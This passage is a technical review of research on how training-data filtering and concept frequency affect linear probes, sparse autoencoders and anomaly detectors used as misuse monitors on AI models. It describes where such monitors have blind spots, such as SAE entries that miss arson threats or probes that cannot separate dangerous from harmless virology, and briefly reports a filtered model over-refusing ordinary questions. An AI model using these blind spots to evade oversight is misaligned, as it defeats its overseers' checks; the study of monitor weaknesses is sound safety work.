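Two years earlier, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) had removed toxic text from training data in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two public datasets, C4 and the more varied Pile. To filter the data, they used an automated classifier to score each document's toxicity from 0 to 1 and removed those above a threshold. They then fine-tuned each model to recognise toxic text and tested it on four sets of examples. The results for C4 are below; higher scores are better.

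| Documents removed | Data kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92.2% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 |

The strictest filter lowered performance by 5.2% on average, but the loss varied widely between benchmarks. It was 0.9 points on ToxiGen, close to the difference that Li and colleagues found with probes on the same benchmark, and 8.6 points on the last round of DynaHate, a collection of adversarial examples. Li and colleagues may therefore have tested their probes on a benchmark where the effect happens to be small. With the Pile, a similar reduction in data lowered average performance by only 2.7%.

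The strictest filter also discarded 39% of C4, and a model that trains on less text might be worse at everything. Less text is unlikely to explain the whole loss, given other results from the study by Longpre and colleagues. A filter for writing quality removed more than half of C4 and improved the recognition of toxic text by 1.8%. Removing academic papers, 13% of the Pile, made no difference, and removing biomedical papers, 15% of the Pile, lowered the average by only 0.2%. Removing books lowered it by 1.3% and removing a collection of popular web pages lowered it by 1.5%, though each was only about 7% of the data. Books and web pages contained the most toxic text, but they are also unusually varied, which may account for part of the difference.

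Longpre and colleagues updated all of the models' weights during fine-tuning, and the gap remained. This fits the argument that fine-tuning on limited data recovers little of what pretraining left out. A probe on frozen features can adapt less, so a monitor that uses one might lose more, but the study did not include probes.

The same study gives indirect evidence about hazards too new to appear in the pretraining data. Models pretrained on web pages from one year did worse on news, tweets and scientific papers from other years, even after fine-tuning on examples from those years. For the 1.5-billion-parameter models, performance fell by an average of about 0.4 points per year of mismatch. That drop is small for ordinary text, where most of the vocabulary carries over from year to year, but it could be larger for text about a new drug or a new family of malware.

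### Removing a whole field

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that models with medical content filtered out of their training could still recognise medical text, although the results above suggest they should be poor at it. Rathi and Radford wanted to keep models from acquiring dangerous skills, and used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on educational web pages, and filtered medical content in three ways: dropping whole documents, leaving medical tokens in the text but not training the model to predict them, and replacing each medical token with a placeholder.

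The filters became more effective as the models grew. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in unrelated subjects.

Rathi and Radford then trained a linear probe on each model to separate medical tokens from others, using 2.05 million labelled tokens and trying every layer. The probes on filtered models were only slightly worse than those on unfiltered ones. The gap was largest for small models with token filtering and closed as the models grew. The largest filtered models had learned almost nothing about medicine, but a linear probe could still identify medical tokens from their activations.

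Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained on document-filtered data learned the task poorly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

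Their explanation is that the probe separates material the model has trained on from material it has not. Medical text is unfamiliar to a filtered model, the activations reflect this in some way, and a linear probe can pick up the difference even if the model has no feature for medicine. Unfamiliarity is little help in detecting toxicity, because a model trained only on clean text has still seen most of the words in an insult, though in other contexts. To recognise the insult, the model has to represent how those words combine.

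### Dangerous and harmless cases in the same field

If this explanation is right, a filtered model should have trouble telling one unfamiliar subject from another. Rathi and Radford tested this with medical papers on neurology and on infectious disease. Probes on models with token filtering separated either subject from non-medical text about as well as probes on the unfiltered model did, but were substantially worse at separating the two subjects from each other.

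Models trained with document filtering did much better at this, which suggests that models can learn a good deal from a little exposure. The document filter dropped 18% of documents, but about 77% contained at least one medical token, so many medical terms remained in documents about other things. The researchers also found evidence of this when they deliberately introduced errors into an accurate token filter: even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective.

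The neurology test covered only models with 61 million parameters, the smallest size. The gap in recognising medical text closed in larger models, and the gap within medicine might close too. So far, the evidence for this kind of blind spot comes from one pair of subjects, tested at one model size.

The distinction matters for monitors because most dangerous requests resemble harmless ones. A virologist might ask how to weaken a virus for a vaccine, and an attacker might ask how to make the same virus spread more easily. Both questions use virology terms, so if a model has trained on no virology, a probe might mark both as unfamiliar and be unable to separate them. If one virology question in 1,000 is dangerous, a detector that recognises only the field would raise 999 false alarms for every dangerous question.

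An ordinary benchmark could easily miss this failure. If the dangerous examples concern viruses and the harmless ones concern cooking and tax returns, a detector of unfamiliar text could have an AUROC close to 1. A benchmark can reveal the failure only if its harmless examples come from the same field as the dangerous ones. A developer willing to block the whole field does not need to tell dangerous text from harmless text within it, and Rathi and Radford's results are encouraging for that purpose.

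A more precise filter might help a monitor. If a developer removed only the dangerous part of virology, dangerous requests would be unfamiliar to the model and harmless ones familiar, a contrast that the probes detect well. However, such a probe might also flag anything else the model had not trained on, such as a new laboratory technique or a question in an uncommon language. Real filters are also less precise than this. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) used a list of keywords to remove text related to biological weapons. In one stage of training, the keywords matched 9.4% of documents, and a more precise classifier flagged only about half of these as concerning.

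### Knowledge and propensities

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens with and without this filter. The filtered models did poorly on questions about potentially dangerous biology, and up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens largely failed to teach them the subject. In earlier work, filters for toxic or generally harmful text had not produced such lasting effects. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that a filter can remove precise knowledge, such as a laboratory procedure, because it comes from a small number of documents. They suggest that propensities, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests, are harder to filter out because they do not depend on precise knowledge and a model can develop them from many kinds of text.

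The hypothesis is about model behavior, and the authors call it speculation. If it also holds for features, filtering would remove detailed distinctions within a technical field, while a property like toxicity would become somewhat harder to read but not disappear. That fits the probe results so far. Deception would presumably count as a propensity, like toxicity, since stories, news reports and court records are full of it.

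Rathi and Radford attribute the same contrast to whether the model has trained on the relevant tokens. The two accounts differ for hazards made of familiar parts, such as computer attacks. Knowing how to exploit a particular flaw is precise knowledge, so a filter should be able to remove it. But attack code uses the same commands and libraries as ordinary software, so little about it would be unfamiliar to a model that had trained on other code. A filter could then remove knowledge of attacks without leaving the signal that made medical text so easy to recognise. Nobody appears to have tested this.

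The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance in text retrieved by a search tool. A developer would therefore still need a monitor, and it would have to work on subjects that appear in the prompt but were missing from the training data. The model might compute useful features from the retrieved text, but O'Brien and colleagues did not examine the activations. They note that researchers have hardly studied how this kind of ignorance appears inside a network.

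### Filtering in released models

Developers already filter the data for models they release. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported in October that the Chinese company Moonshot had reduced the ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training data and from its environments for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns by trial and error. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the model scored 81% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor.

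The filters on other models are less specific. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, describes removing sexual content and personal data before pretraining. Reflection plans to add filters for individual harms in future models.

No published study seems to compare a misuse probe on a filtered model with the same probe on an unfiltered version. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) evaluates probes for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on released Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but does not vary their pretraining data. The probes in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) are the closest match to Moonshot's case. Each probe is specific to one model, and it is an open question whether the approach transfers to other deployed systems.

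Kimi K3.1 Pro probably still has the features that a probe for cyberattacks would need, because a model that succeeds on 81% of tasks involving software flaws must represent a great deal about them. The concern is greater for models like Rathi and Radford's, which had almost no medical knowledge. Moonshot could settle this for its own model by running the same probe on both versions. Outside researchers could do something similar for biology, because O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models. The most informative test would be whether a probe can separate dangerous virology questions from harmless ones.

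### How far the results extend to large models

The models in these experiments are much smaller than those that companies monitor and were trained on much less text. A subject that makes up one token in a million accounts for about 20,000 tokens in the smallest dataset of Li and colleagues, but about 24 million in the pretraining data for Reflection's Beam. A large model may therefore learn a feature that a small model misses at the same frequency. The closing gap in Rathi and Radford's probes is consistent with this, although they also found that deliberate filtering suppresses knowledge more strongly in larger models. Size could help with subjects that are naturally rare but do little for subjects that a developer has thoroughly removed.

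The topics are also proxies for rare safety-critical features. Toxicity, medicine and birds are convenient because they have many labelled examples, but none of them is rare in ordinary data. The researchers did not measure recall at low false-positive rates either, and a one-point difference in average accuracy could correspond to a large or negligible difference in that recall.

The biggest gap in these experiments is the range of frequencies they tested. Li and colleagues went from no 4chan text straight to 5%, and Rathi and Radford compared a common subject with one they had almost eliminated. Many real hazards probably fall in between, at one token in a million to one in a thousand, and testing that range properly would take several training runs at each of many frequencies.

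## What the internals of released models show about rare concepts

The training data of every released model contain some concepts millions of times and others only a handful of times. If the data are public, researchers can count how often each concept appears and compare the counts with how well the model represents it. This takes far less compute than training new models with data added or removed, and it can cover larger models and rarer concepts. But rare concepts also differ from common ones in other ways, so an apparent effect of frequency may have another cause.

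### Accuracy and the number of training images

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, appeared in five public datasets used to train models that connect images with text. They took the concepts from 27 test sets and counted the image-caption pairs in which both the image and the caption contained the concept. They then tested 10 versions of CLIP, which matches images with captions, and 24 image generators. CLIP does zero-shot classification, which means it chooses the class name that best fits an image without using labelled examples from the test set.

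Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count n:

A(n) ≈ A(100) + b · log₁₀(n / 100)

Suppose that a model recognises a concept with 100 training images 30% of the time, and that b, the gain from each tenfold increase in images, is 8 percentage points (both numbers are made up). The first 8 points of improvement take 900 more images, the next 8 take 9,000 and the next 8 take 90,000. To reach 70%, the dataset would need 10 million images of the concept. If a developer added another hundred photographs of an unusual hazard to the pretraining data, the recognition rate would rise by only about 2.4 points.

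Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on common concepts only because the training data contain more near-copies of the test images. They removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a dataset of 200 million. Models trained on the rest were much less accurate overall, but the trend toward higher accuracy on common concepts remained. It also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

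They then built a test set, "Let It Wag!", from 290 of the least frequent concepts, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes. Among the larger models, however, the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose, and each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

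These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their absolute scores are now mainly of historical interest. Zero-shot accuracy is also an indirect measure of whether a monitor could detect a rare concept from a model's features. If the word "wormsnake" was rare in the training data, a model may fail to name the animal even if its image features separate wormsnakes from other snakes. A probe trained on labelled photographs could still use those features to identify wormsnakes, because it does not rely on the model's association between the word and the image.

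### A frequency threshold for factual relations

A year later, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for an effect of frequency in the activations themselves. They studied facts that link a subject to an object, as in "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". Let s be the model's activations for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, and o the final activations from which it predicts "trumpet". The computation between them passes through many nonlinear layers. A linear relational embedding replaces it with a single linear map,

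o ≈ W s + b

which has to work for every musician. To fit it, Merullo and colleagues took eight examples of the relation, each in a prompt that also gave the model a few other examples. For each one they computed the derivatives of o with respect to s, which describe how a small change in the subject's activations alters the result. W is the average of these derivatives, and b is the average remainder.

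The causality score shows whether the map captures what the model computes. The researchers used W in reverse to find a change in s that should turn the answer from "trumpet" into "guitar", then made that change inside the model and checked whether it predicted "guitar". The score is the share of such edits that succeed.

They applied this to 25 relations, such as those between countries and their capitals or people and their mothers. The developers of the OLMo models released the training data in order, along with copies of the models saved during training, so Merullo and colleagues could count how often each subject and object had appeared in the same training sequence by each of eight points, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. A relation's average number of co-occurrences correlated with its causality score at 0.82. The correlations were lower for counts of the subject alone (0.66)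 and the object alone (0.59).

The average causality score exceeded 0.9, which the researchers consider nearly perfectly linear, once there were more than about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Larger models may therefore need fewer examples, though three models are too few to establish this.

The threshold held at every stage of training, which suggests that the number of exposures matters more than their share of the data. A thousand exposures in the first 41 billion tokens is one per 41 million tokens, but a thousand over the full 2 trillion is one per 2 billion. If similar thresholds apply to models trained on far more text, many subjects that make up a tiny share of the data will still appear often enough to pass them.

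A linear representation can form even when the count is below the threshold. Merullo and colleagues write that one forms "consistently (but not exclusively)" above it. A model can also encode facts that the linear map fails to capture. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, and the causality score for this relation was 44%, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples. The information was in the model, so the feature looks entangled rather than missing.

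Factual relations are also a poor model of most hazards. A relational embedding maps one name to another, whereas a probe sorts inputs into two groups, and no pair of words marks every request with a concealed harmful purpose. Even for eight common-sense relations, such as fruits and their skin colours, the correlation fell to 0.42. The researchers suggest that co-occurrence may poorly measure how often texts convey such a relation. A text can explain what a historian does without using the phrase "researching history". A developer therefore cannot use 1,000 examples as a target for a hazard.

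The same measurements can help estimate how often an object appeared in training data that are secret. Merullo and colleagues trained a second model to make this estimate from the quality of the linear maps. When the second model was trained on OLMo and applied to GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% when it used only the language model's confidence in its answers. But it could fail badly, estimating 974,550 appearances for the constellation Boötes when the true number was 2,817.

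### Why a learned list of features favours common concepts

Counting requires a researcher to name each concept in advance. The list of candidate features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns might instead reveal ones that nobody thought to look for, but SAE training favours common features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a simple argument for this. Suppose that feature i is active in a share pᵢ of cases. Without an entry for it, the SAE incurs an error of 1 whenever the feature is active. With an entry, it incurs only a small penalty λ for using the entry. The entry therefore lowers the average training loss by

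pᵢ (1 − λ)

If features are simply on or off and do not overlap, an entry for a feature active in one token in 100 reduces the loss 100,000 times as much as an entry for one active in one token in 10 million. With room for N entries, the loss is then lowest when each of the N most common features gets one.

Some common features might also take up many entries each. A feature can vary continuously, like a position on a circle. The SAE can then reduce its loss a little by covering the circle with dozens of narrow entries. In a simulation where adding entries for a single common feature kept reducing the loss, an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether this happens in real models. In some of their toy examples, extra entries soon stopped helping.

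*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the largest early search for features in a commercial model, found features for common concepts more often than for rare ones, as expected. The researchers trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. To look for a concept, they gave the model a prompt that named it and noted the five most active entries. Claude then described what activated each entry, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE.

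Chemical elements that often appear in text almost always had an entry, while rarely mentioned ones did not. Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern for cities, animals and foods. They counted an entry as "alive" if it was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. A concept had an even chance of having its own entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive entries. The largest SAE had about 12 million alive entries out of 34 million, so its threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. For an even chance of having an entry for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, an SAE would need about a billion alive entries. Some of the entries counted as "dead" may still have represented rare concepts, because an entry for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would usually be inactive throughout a sample of 10 million.

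The same SAEs contained features related to deception, power-seeking, biological weapons and security flaws in code. People write about these topics at length, so finding features for them is consistent with the frequency rule. Templeton and colleagues caution that a model can represent the concept of lying without producing lies.

An entry can also exist and still miss part of its concept. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes feature absorption, in which a general entry develops "blind spots" because more specialised entries take over some of its cases. Suppose a list has one entry for threats and another for threats of arson. If both were active for every arson threat, the arson entry would never be active without the general one. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that the best list by the usual training objective never contains such an entry. The SAE can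 satisfy this condition by leaving the general entry inactive for arson threats, and a monitor that checked only that entry would then miss them. Real SAEs met Dorrell's conditions on their own training data but failed them increasingly as the test data became less similar to it. An SAE trained on ordinary text may therefore describe unusual inputs, including hazardous ones, less faithfully.

### Absent from the list but present in the model

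A concept without an entry isn't necessarily a missing feature. An SAE splits the activations h into a part that its entries can describe and a remainder r:

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + r

where each d is the direction of an entry and each f is how active that entry is. Information about a concept can survive in either part. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which the model could identify by combining an entry for large non-capital cities with one for places in New York state. The remainder can also be large. Their SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained.

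Many concepts may well be readable by a linear probe but have no feature of their own in an SAE the size of Templeton and colleagues' largest. A subject that appears once in 100 million tokens appears 100,000 times in a corpus of 10 trillion, far more than the few thousand co-occurrences that produced linear representations in the models Merullo and colleagues studied. But it would have to be about eight times more common to have an even chance of its own feature in that SAE. The comparison is rough because the two thresholds concern different kinds of concept.

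A developer with labelled examples can test for a concept by training a linear probe on the raw activations. If a probe trained only on the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct also detects the concept, the SAE has left out information that the detector could have used.

### Autoencoders for rare subjects

If general SAEs neglect rare concepts, a developer can train one on text where those concepts are common. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested this with physics, starting from a general SAE with 16,384 entries for the language model Gemma-2b. They took 9,200 tokens of physics papers as a seed and used a search model to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a general web corpus. They then trained the SAE further on that text. The specialised SAE needed no more entries than the general one.

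To measure coverage, Muhamed and colleagues checked which words the entries promote most strongly in the model's predictions. The specialised SAE covered a much larger share of rare physics words than an SAE trained further on the whole web corpus. In the Claude study, Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on nearly the same mixture of text as the model, so they could not tell whether rare elements lacked entries because of the model's training or the SAE's. Muhamed and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the SAE's data, so at least some of the rare concepts were already in the model.

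They also tried a training objective that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples. In place of the average of the losses L₁ to L_N in a batch, it minimises

(1/t) · log[(e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N]

where a larger t shifts the emphasis towards the worst cases. Suppose that 999 examples have a loss of 1 and a single rare one has a loss of 10. With ordinary averaging, the rare example has 0.1% of the weight in the next update. At t = 1 it has 89%. The formula favours whatever the SAE reconstructs badly, so corrupted text could benefit as well as rare hazards. Muhamed and colleagues report that this objective improves the detection of rare concepts at some cost in precision.

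In a practical test of specialised sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies after training only on male professors and female nurses. Removing the gender features with specialised SAEs instead of general ones raised accuracy by 12.5% for the group it classified least accurately. This shows that specialised features can be more useful, but gender is not a rare concept. The method also needs seed examples of the subject, so it cannot find a hazard that nobody has thought of.

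In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) propose a newer approach that changes how the SAE learns. Under plain gradient descent, rare features are learned slowly even when the list has room for them. The average correction to a feature's entry is proportional to ρ, the share of inputs in which the feature is active, so a feature that is 1,000 times rarer is learned 1,000 times more slowly. The new method divides out this factor, and the researchers prove that, under simplifying assumptions, every entry is then learned at the same rate.

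On synthetic data with 16,384 known features, their method detected the rarest quarter better than the other SAEs they tested. On a real model, Gemma-2-2B, detectors restricted to one SAE entry averaged 78.9% accuracy over 113 classification tasks with their method, compared with 77.4% for the best competitor trained on the same amount of data. The differences were smaller when detectors could use five entries. The 113 tasks do not specifically test rare concepts, so the evidence that the method recovers rare features comes from synthetic data.

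### SAE probes and plain linear probes

A linear probe doesn't need an SAE, but an SAE could in principle help when labels are scarce. If one SAE entry already matched the hazard, a developer would have to fit only a few weights instead of thousands. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained a linear probe on the 16 or 128 SAE entries whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

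The researchers tested whether adding these SAE probes to five standard methods, including linear and nonlinear probes, would improve results. For each task, they chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on new data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples or when one class was as rare as 5%. When some labels were wrong, plain linear probes did better on average than SAE probes.

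An earlier experiment at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the comparison was too easy on them. The experiment pooled each SAE entry by taking its maximum over all the tokens in a text, and did the same with the raw activations, for which this method works badly. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared pooled SAE probes with plain probes that read only the last token, the SAE probes did better on 19.6% of datasets. This fell to 8.7% against probes that could learn which tokens to attend to.

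SAE probes were also often worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. For example, a single SAE entry, which an automated description labelled as mentions of living rooms, detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the entry did not respond to the French phrase. A developer who trusted the label would have expected the entry to work in both languages.

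Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion on a task closer to safety, detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes. This result and parallel work led the team to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that classifiers of malicious prompts can rely on accidental clues in their datasets, whether they are built on SAE features or raw activations.

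In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, OpenAI researchers Tillman and Mossing (2025) report the opposite in one setting: SAE-based probes outperform probes on raw activations when little computation is available at inference time. When more is available, they recommend first describing the monitoring task to the model and then probing its activations. Vafaii and colleagues compared their improved SAE only with other SAEs, not with linear probes, so their gains do not settle the question either.

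For a known hazard with labelled examples, it therefore makes sense to start with a plain linear probe. But the comparisons provide little evidence about very rare hazards, because the rarest class Kantamneni and colleagues tested made up 5% of cases, and they measured AUROC rather than recall at low false-positive rates. An SAE may still be useful for exploring a model before anyone knows what to label.

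### What else differs between common and rare concepts

Frequent concepts are often easier to recognise. To identify a tropical kingbird, a model must distinguish it from several similar birds, whereas many common objects have no close lookalikes. Text about common concepts also tends to include more definitions and more varied examples. Udandarao and colleagues controlled for the similarity between training and test images, but not for how hard each concept is to distinguish.

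Merullo and colleagues partly address this by following the same relations through training. Matching countries to capitals is equally difficult at every checkpoint, although the model's general ability changes. Relations with enough co-occurrences already had good linear maps at the earliest checkpoint, when the model had seen only about 2% of its training data, which means long training alone cannot explain the pattern. The researchers still make no causal claim, because they could not afford to pretrain models with different co-occurrence counts.

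Rare concepts are also hard to measure. Templeton and colleagues counted concepts by searching for single words, which overstates the frequency of an element like lead, whose name has other meanings. They also relied on Claude's descriptions of SAE entries, and Claude may describe familiar concepts more precisely than obscure ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that scores for matching SAE entries to labelled concepts in images appear to depend on how frequent the concepts are. Even an untrained SAE scored steadily higher as its number of entries grew, because more entries create more chances of an accidental match. Researchers therefore need to subtract the matches an untrained SAE of the same size would produce before concluding that a larger SAE contains more rare concepts.

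The frequency of hazards in pretraining data is even harder to measure. A search can find the word "ransomware", but not every polite message that is part of a fraud, and people who plan harm may avoid the obvious words. One way to separate the effects of frequency and difficulty would be to invent facts of equal complexity, insert them into the pretraining data at different frequencies, and fit the same probe to each.

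## Anomaly detectors built on general-purpose image features

The probes described so far learned from labelled examples of the concept they had to detect, whereas an anomaly detector can be trained only on normal cases. Researchers have tested such detectors mostly on images, and their results seem to conflict. Detectors built on frozen features now make almost no errors on the standard benchmark of factory photographs, but similar detectors barely beat chance at spotting an unfamiliar facial expression.

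### Measuring distance from normal cases

To build the simplest detector of this kind, a developer runs normal images through the frozen network and stores their activations as a set M. The nearest-neighbour score of a new case with activations z is its distance from the closest stored entry:

a(z) = min ‖z − m‖ over all m in M

Many image networks divide a picture into small patches and compute a separate list of activations for each, so a detector can score every patch. *ShiftSplit-AD* (Muhamath, 2026) used 521 photographs of normal aero-engine blades. Each photograph has 256 patches, and the detector stores a list of 384 activations for each patch, or 133,376 lists in total. It scores a whole image by averaging the five highest patch scores, so a small scratch can raise an alarm even if the rest of the blade is perfect.

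The Mahalanobis distance summarizes the normal cases using only their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and which activations vary together.

D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to a difference that is common among normal cases. Suppose one dimension tracks brightness, with a standard deviation of 10 among normal images, and an independent one tracks edge sharpness, with a standard deviation of 1. An image that is 10 units brighter than average is further from the average in Euclidean distance than one whose sharpness is off by 5. Its Mahalanobis distance is only 1, however, while that of the image with unusual sharpness is 5.

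Neither formula has any information about which differences are dangerous.

### When features are too rich

Suppose that normal cases vary independently in d dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and that a hazard shifts only the first dimension, by 3. The squared distance of a normal case from the average is then about d, give or take √(2d). The hazard adds 9 to this on average. With 100 dimensions, it has to stand out against ordinary fluctuations of about 14, and with 1,000 dimensions against fluctuations of about 45. If the developer sets the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, recall falls as follows:

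| Dimensions | Recall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1.7% |

A linear probe that learned from labels to read only the first dimension would have 75% recall in every row. Mahalanobis distance does not help, because all dimensions already have the same spread.

This is the toy model of Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*. They prove that for large d, the gap between recall R and the false-positive rate F is approximately

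R − F ≈ Δ² e^(−y²/2) / √(4πd)

where Δ is the size of the shift and y is the number of standard deviations by which the threshold exceeds the normal average. With a hundred times as many dimensions, the detector's advantage over random flagging is ten times smaller. Each feature that a developer keeps in case it reveals some anomaly makes the detector less sensitive to all the others. Real activations often vary together, however, so 1,000 of them may behave like far fewer independent dimensions.

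Reiss and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small set of medical records with eight measurements per patient. They gave a nearest-neighbour detector only healthy patients' records as normal examples and tested whether it flagged people with diabetes. Its performance improved as they added the four most relevant measurements, then declined with each of the remaining four.

### Separating a poor detector from poor features

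A distance-based detector can fail on images because the network's activations omit the relevant attribute or because irrelevant variation hides it. Reiss and colleagues distinguish these cases by comparing two methods on the same activations and test images. The first is the nearest-neighbour detector, which uses only normal images. The second is a linear classifier trained on both normal and anomalous images. If the classifier does much better, the activations contained the information but the distance measure didn't capture it.

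The table shows some of their AUROCs for DINO, a network trained on unlabeled images. In each test, one value of the attribute, such as a happy expression, counted as normal and all other values counted as anomalies.

| Images | Attribute | Nearest neighbour | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer models of cars | Type of car | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Computer models of cars | Camera elevation | 0.774 | 0.837 |
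| Posed faces | Identity | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Posed faces | Expression | 0.600 | 0.892 |
| Celebrity faces | Hair colour | 0.585 | 0.871 |
| Celebrity faces | Beard style | 0.606 | 0.942 |

DINO's activations contained a good deal of information about expressions and beards, but the nearest-neighbour detector hardly used it, which makes it a mistrained detector in this report's terms. By contrast, CSI, which trains its own network on the normal images alone, had an AUROC for expressions of 0.538 with nearest neighbours and only 0.660 with the linear classifier, so the feature was probably missing or entangled in that network. The linear classifier is an oracle in both cases.

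A developer may know which attribute matters even without examples of the hazard. Reiss and colleagues tested whether this knowledge helps by fine-tuning a network to classify normal images by a chosen attribute before measuring distances. This raised the AUROC for spotting an unfamiliar type of car among several normal types from 0.879 to 0.968. When they fine-tuned the network on the direction of the camera instead, the AUROC fell to 0.671, so choosing the wrong attribute can be worse than choosing none.

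Muhamath tried to remove harmless variation automatically. A change of lighting tends to affect many patches in a similar way, while a defect often affects only a few. His method takes the difference between each patch and its nearest normal neighbour, splits these differences into a pattern shared across patches and a part concentrated in a few, and scores only the concentrated part. On engine blades photographed with changes in lighting and viewpoint, this raised the AUROC from 0.678 to 0.729. But on four categories from MVTec AD, the standard benchmark of industrial photographs, it lowered the average from 0.989 to 0.913. The filter also removed patterns that real defects produce across many patches.

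### When features are too poor

Distance scoring cannot detect a difference that the network does not encode. The familiarity hypothesis, proposed by Dietterich and Guyer in 2022 and summarised in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023), holds that anomaly detectors respond to the absence of familiar features and not to the presence of new ones. For example, if a network has learned features for cats and dogs, a photograph of an octopus produces weak activations because it has no fur, ears or paws, so a detector can flag it. If the octopus is beside a cat, the cat features are as strong as ever and the photograph may pass as normal.

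Sivaprasad and Fritz added a second score to capture the part of an image that the network fails to represent. They used a B-cos network, whose whole computation for a given image reduces to a single linear map that a researcher can compare with the image itself. If θ(x) is that map for an image x, the novelty score is

1 − cos(θ(x), x)

which is high when the two have little in common. Adding this score to an ordinary distance from normal images reduced the number of missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult benchmarks. The gains in AUROC were smaller. It rose from 0.864 to 0.893 on MVTec AD, and on a set of car photographs it fell slightly, from 0.908 to 0.905.

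PatchCore, an older detector that applies nearest-neighbour scoring to patches, already had an AUROC of 0.991 on MVTec AD. Sivaprasad and Fritz suggest that patches help because, in a detailed enough map of features, something new can appear only by displacing something familiar. For example, an octopus on a sofa covers part of the sofa, so the sofa features vanish from those patches. The familiarity hypothesis is therefore a greater concern for detectors that summarise a whole image, or a whole message, in one list of activations.

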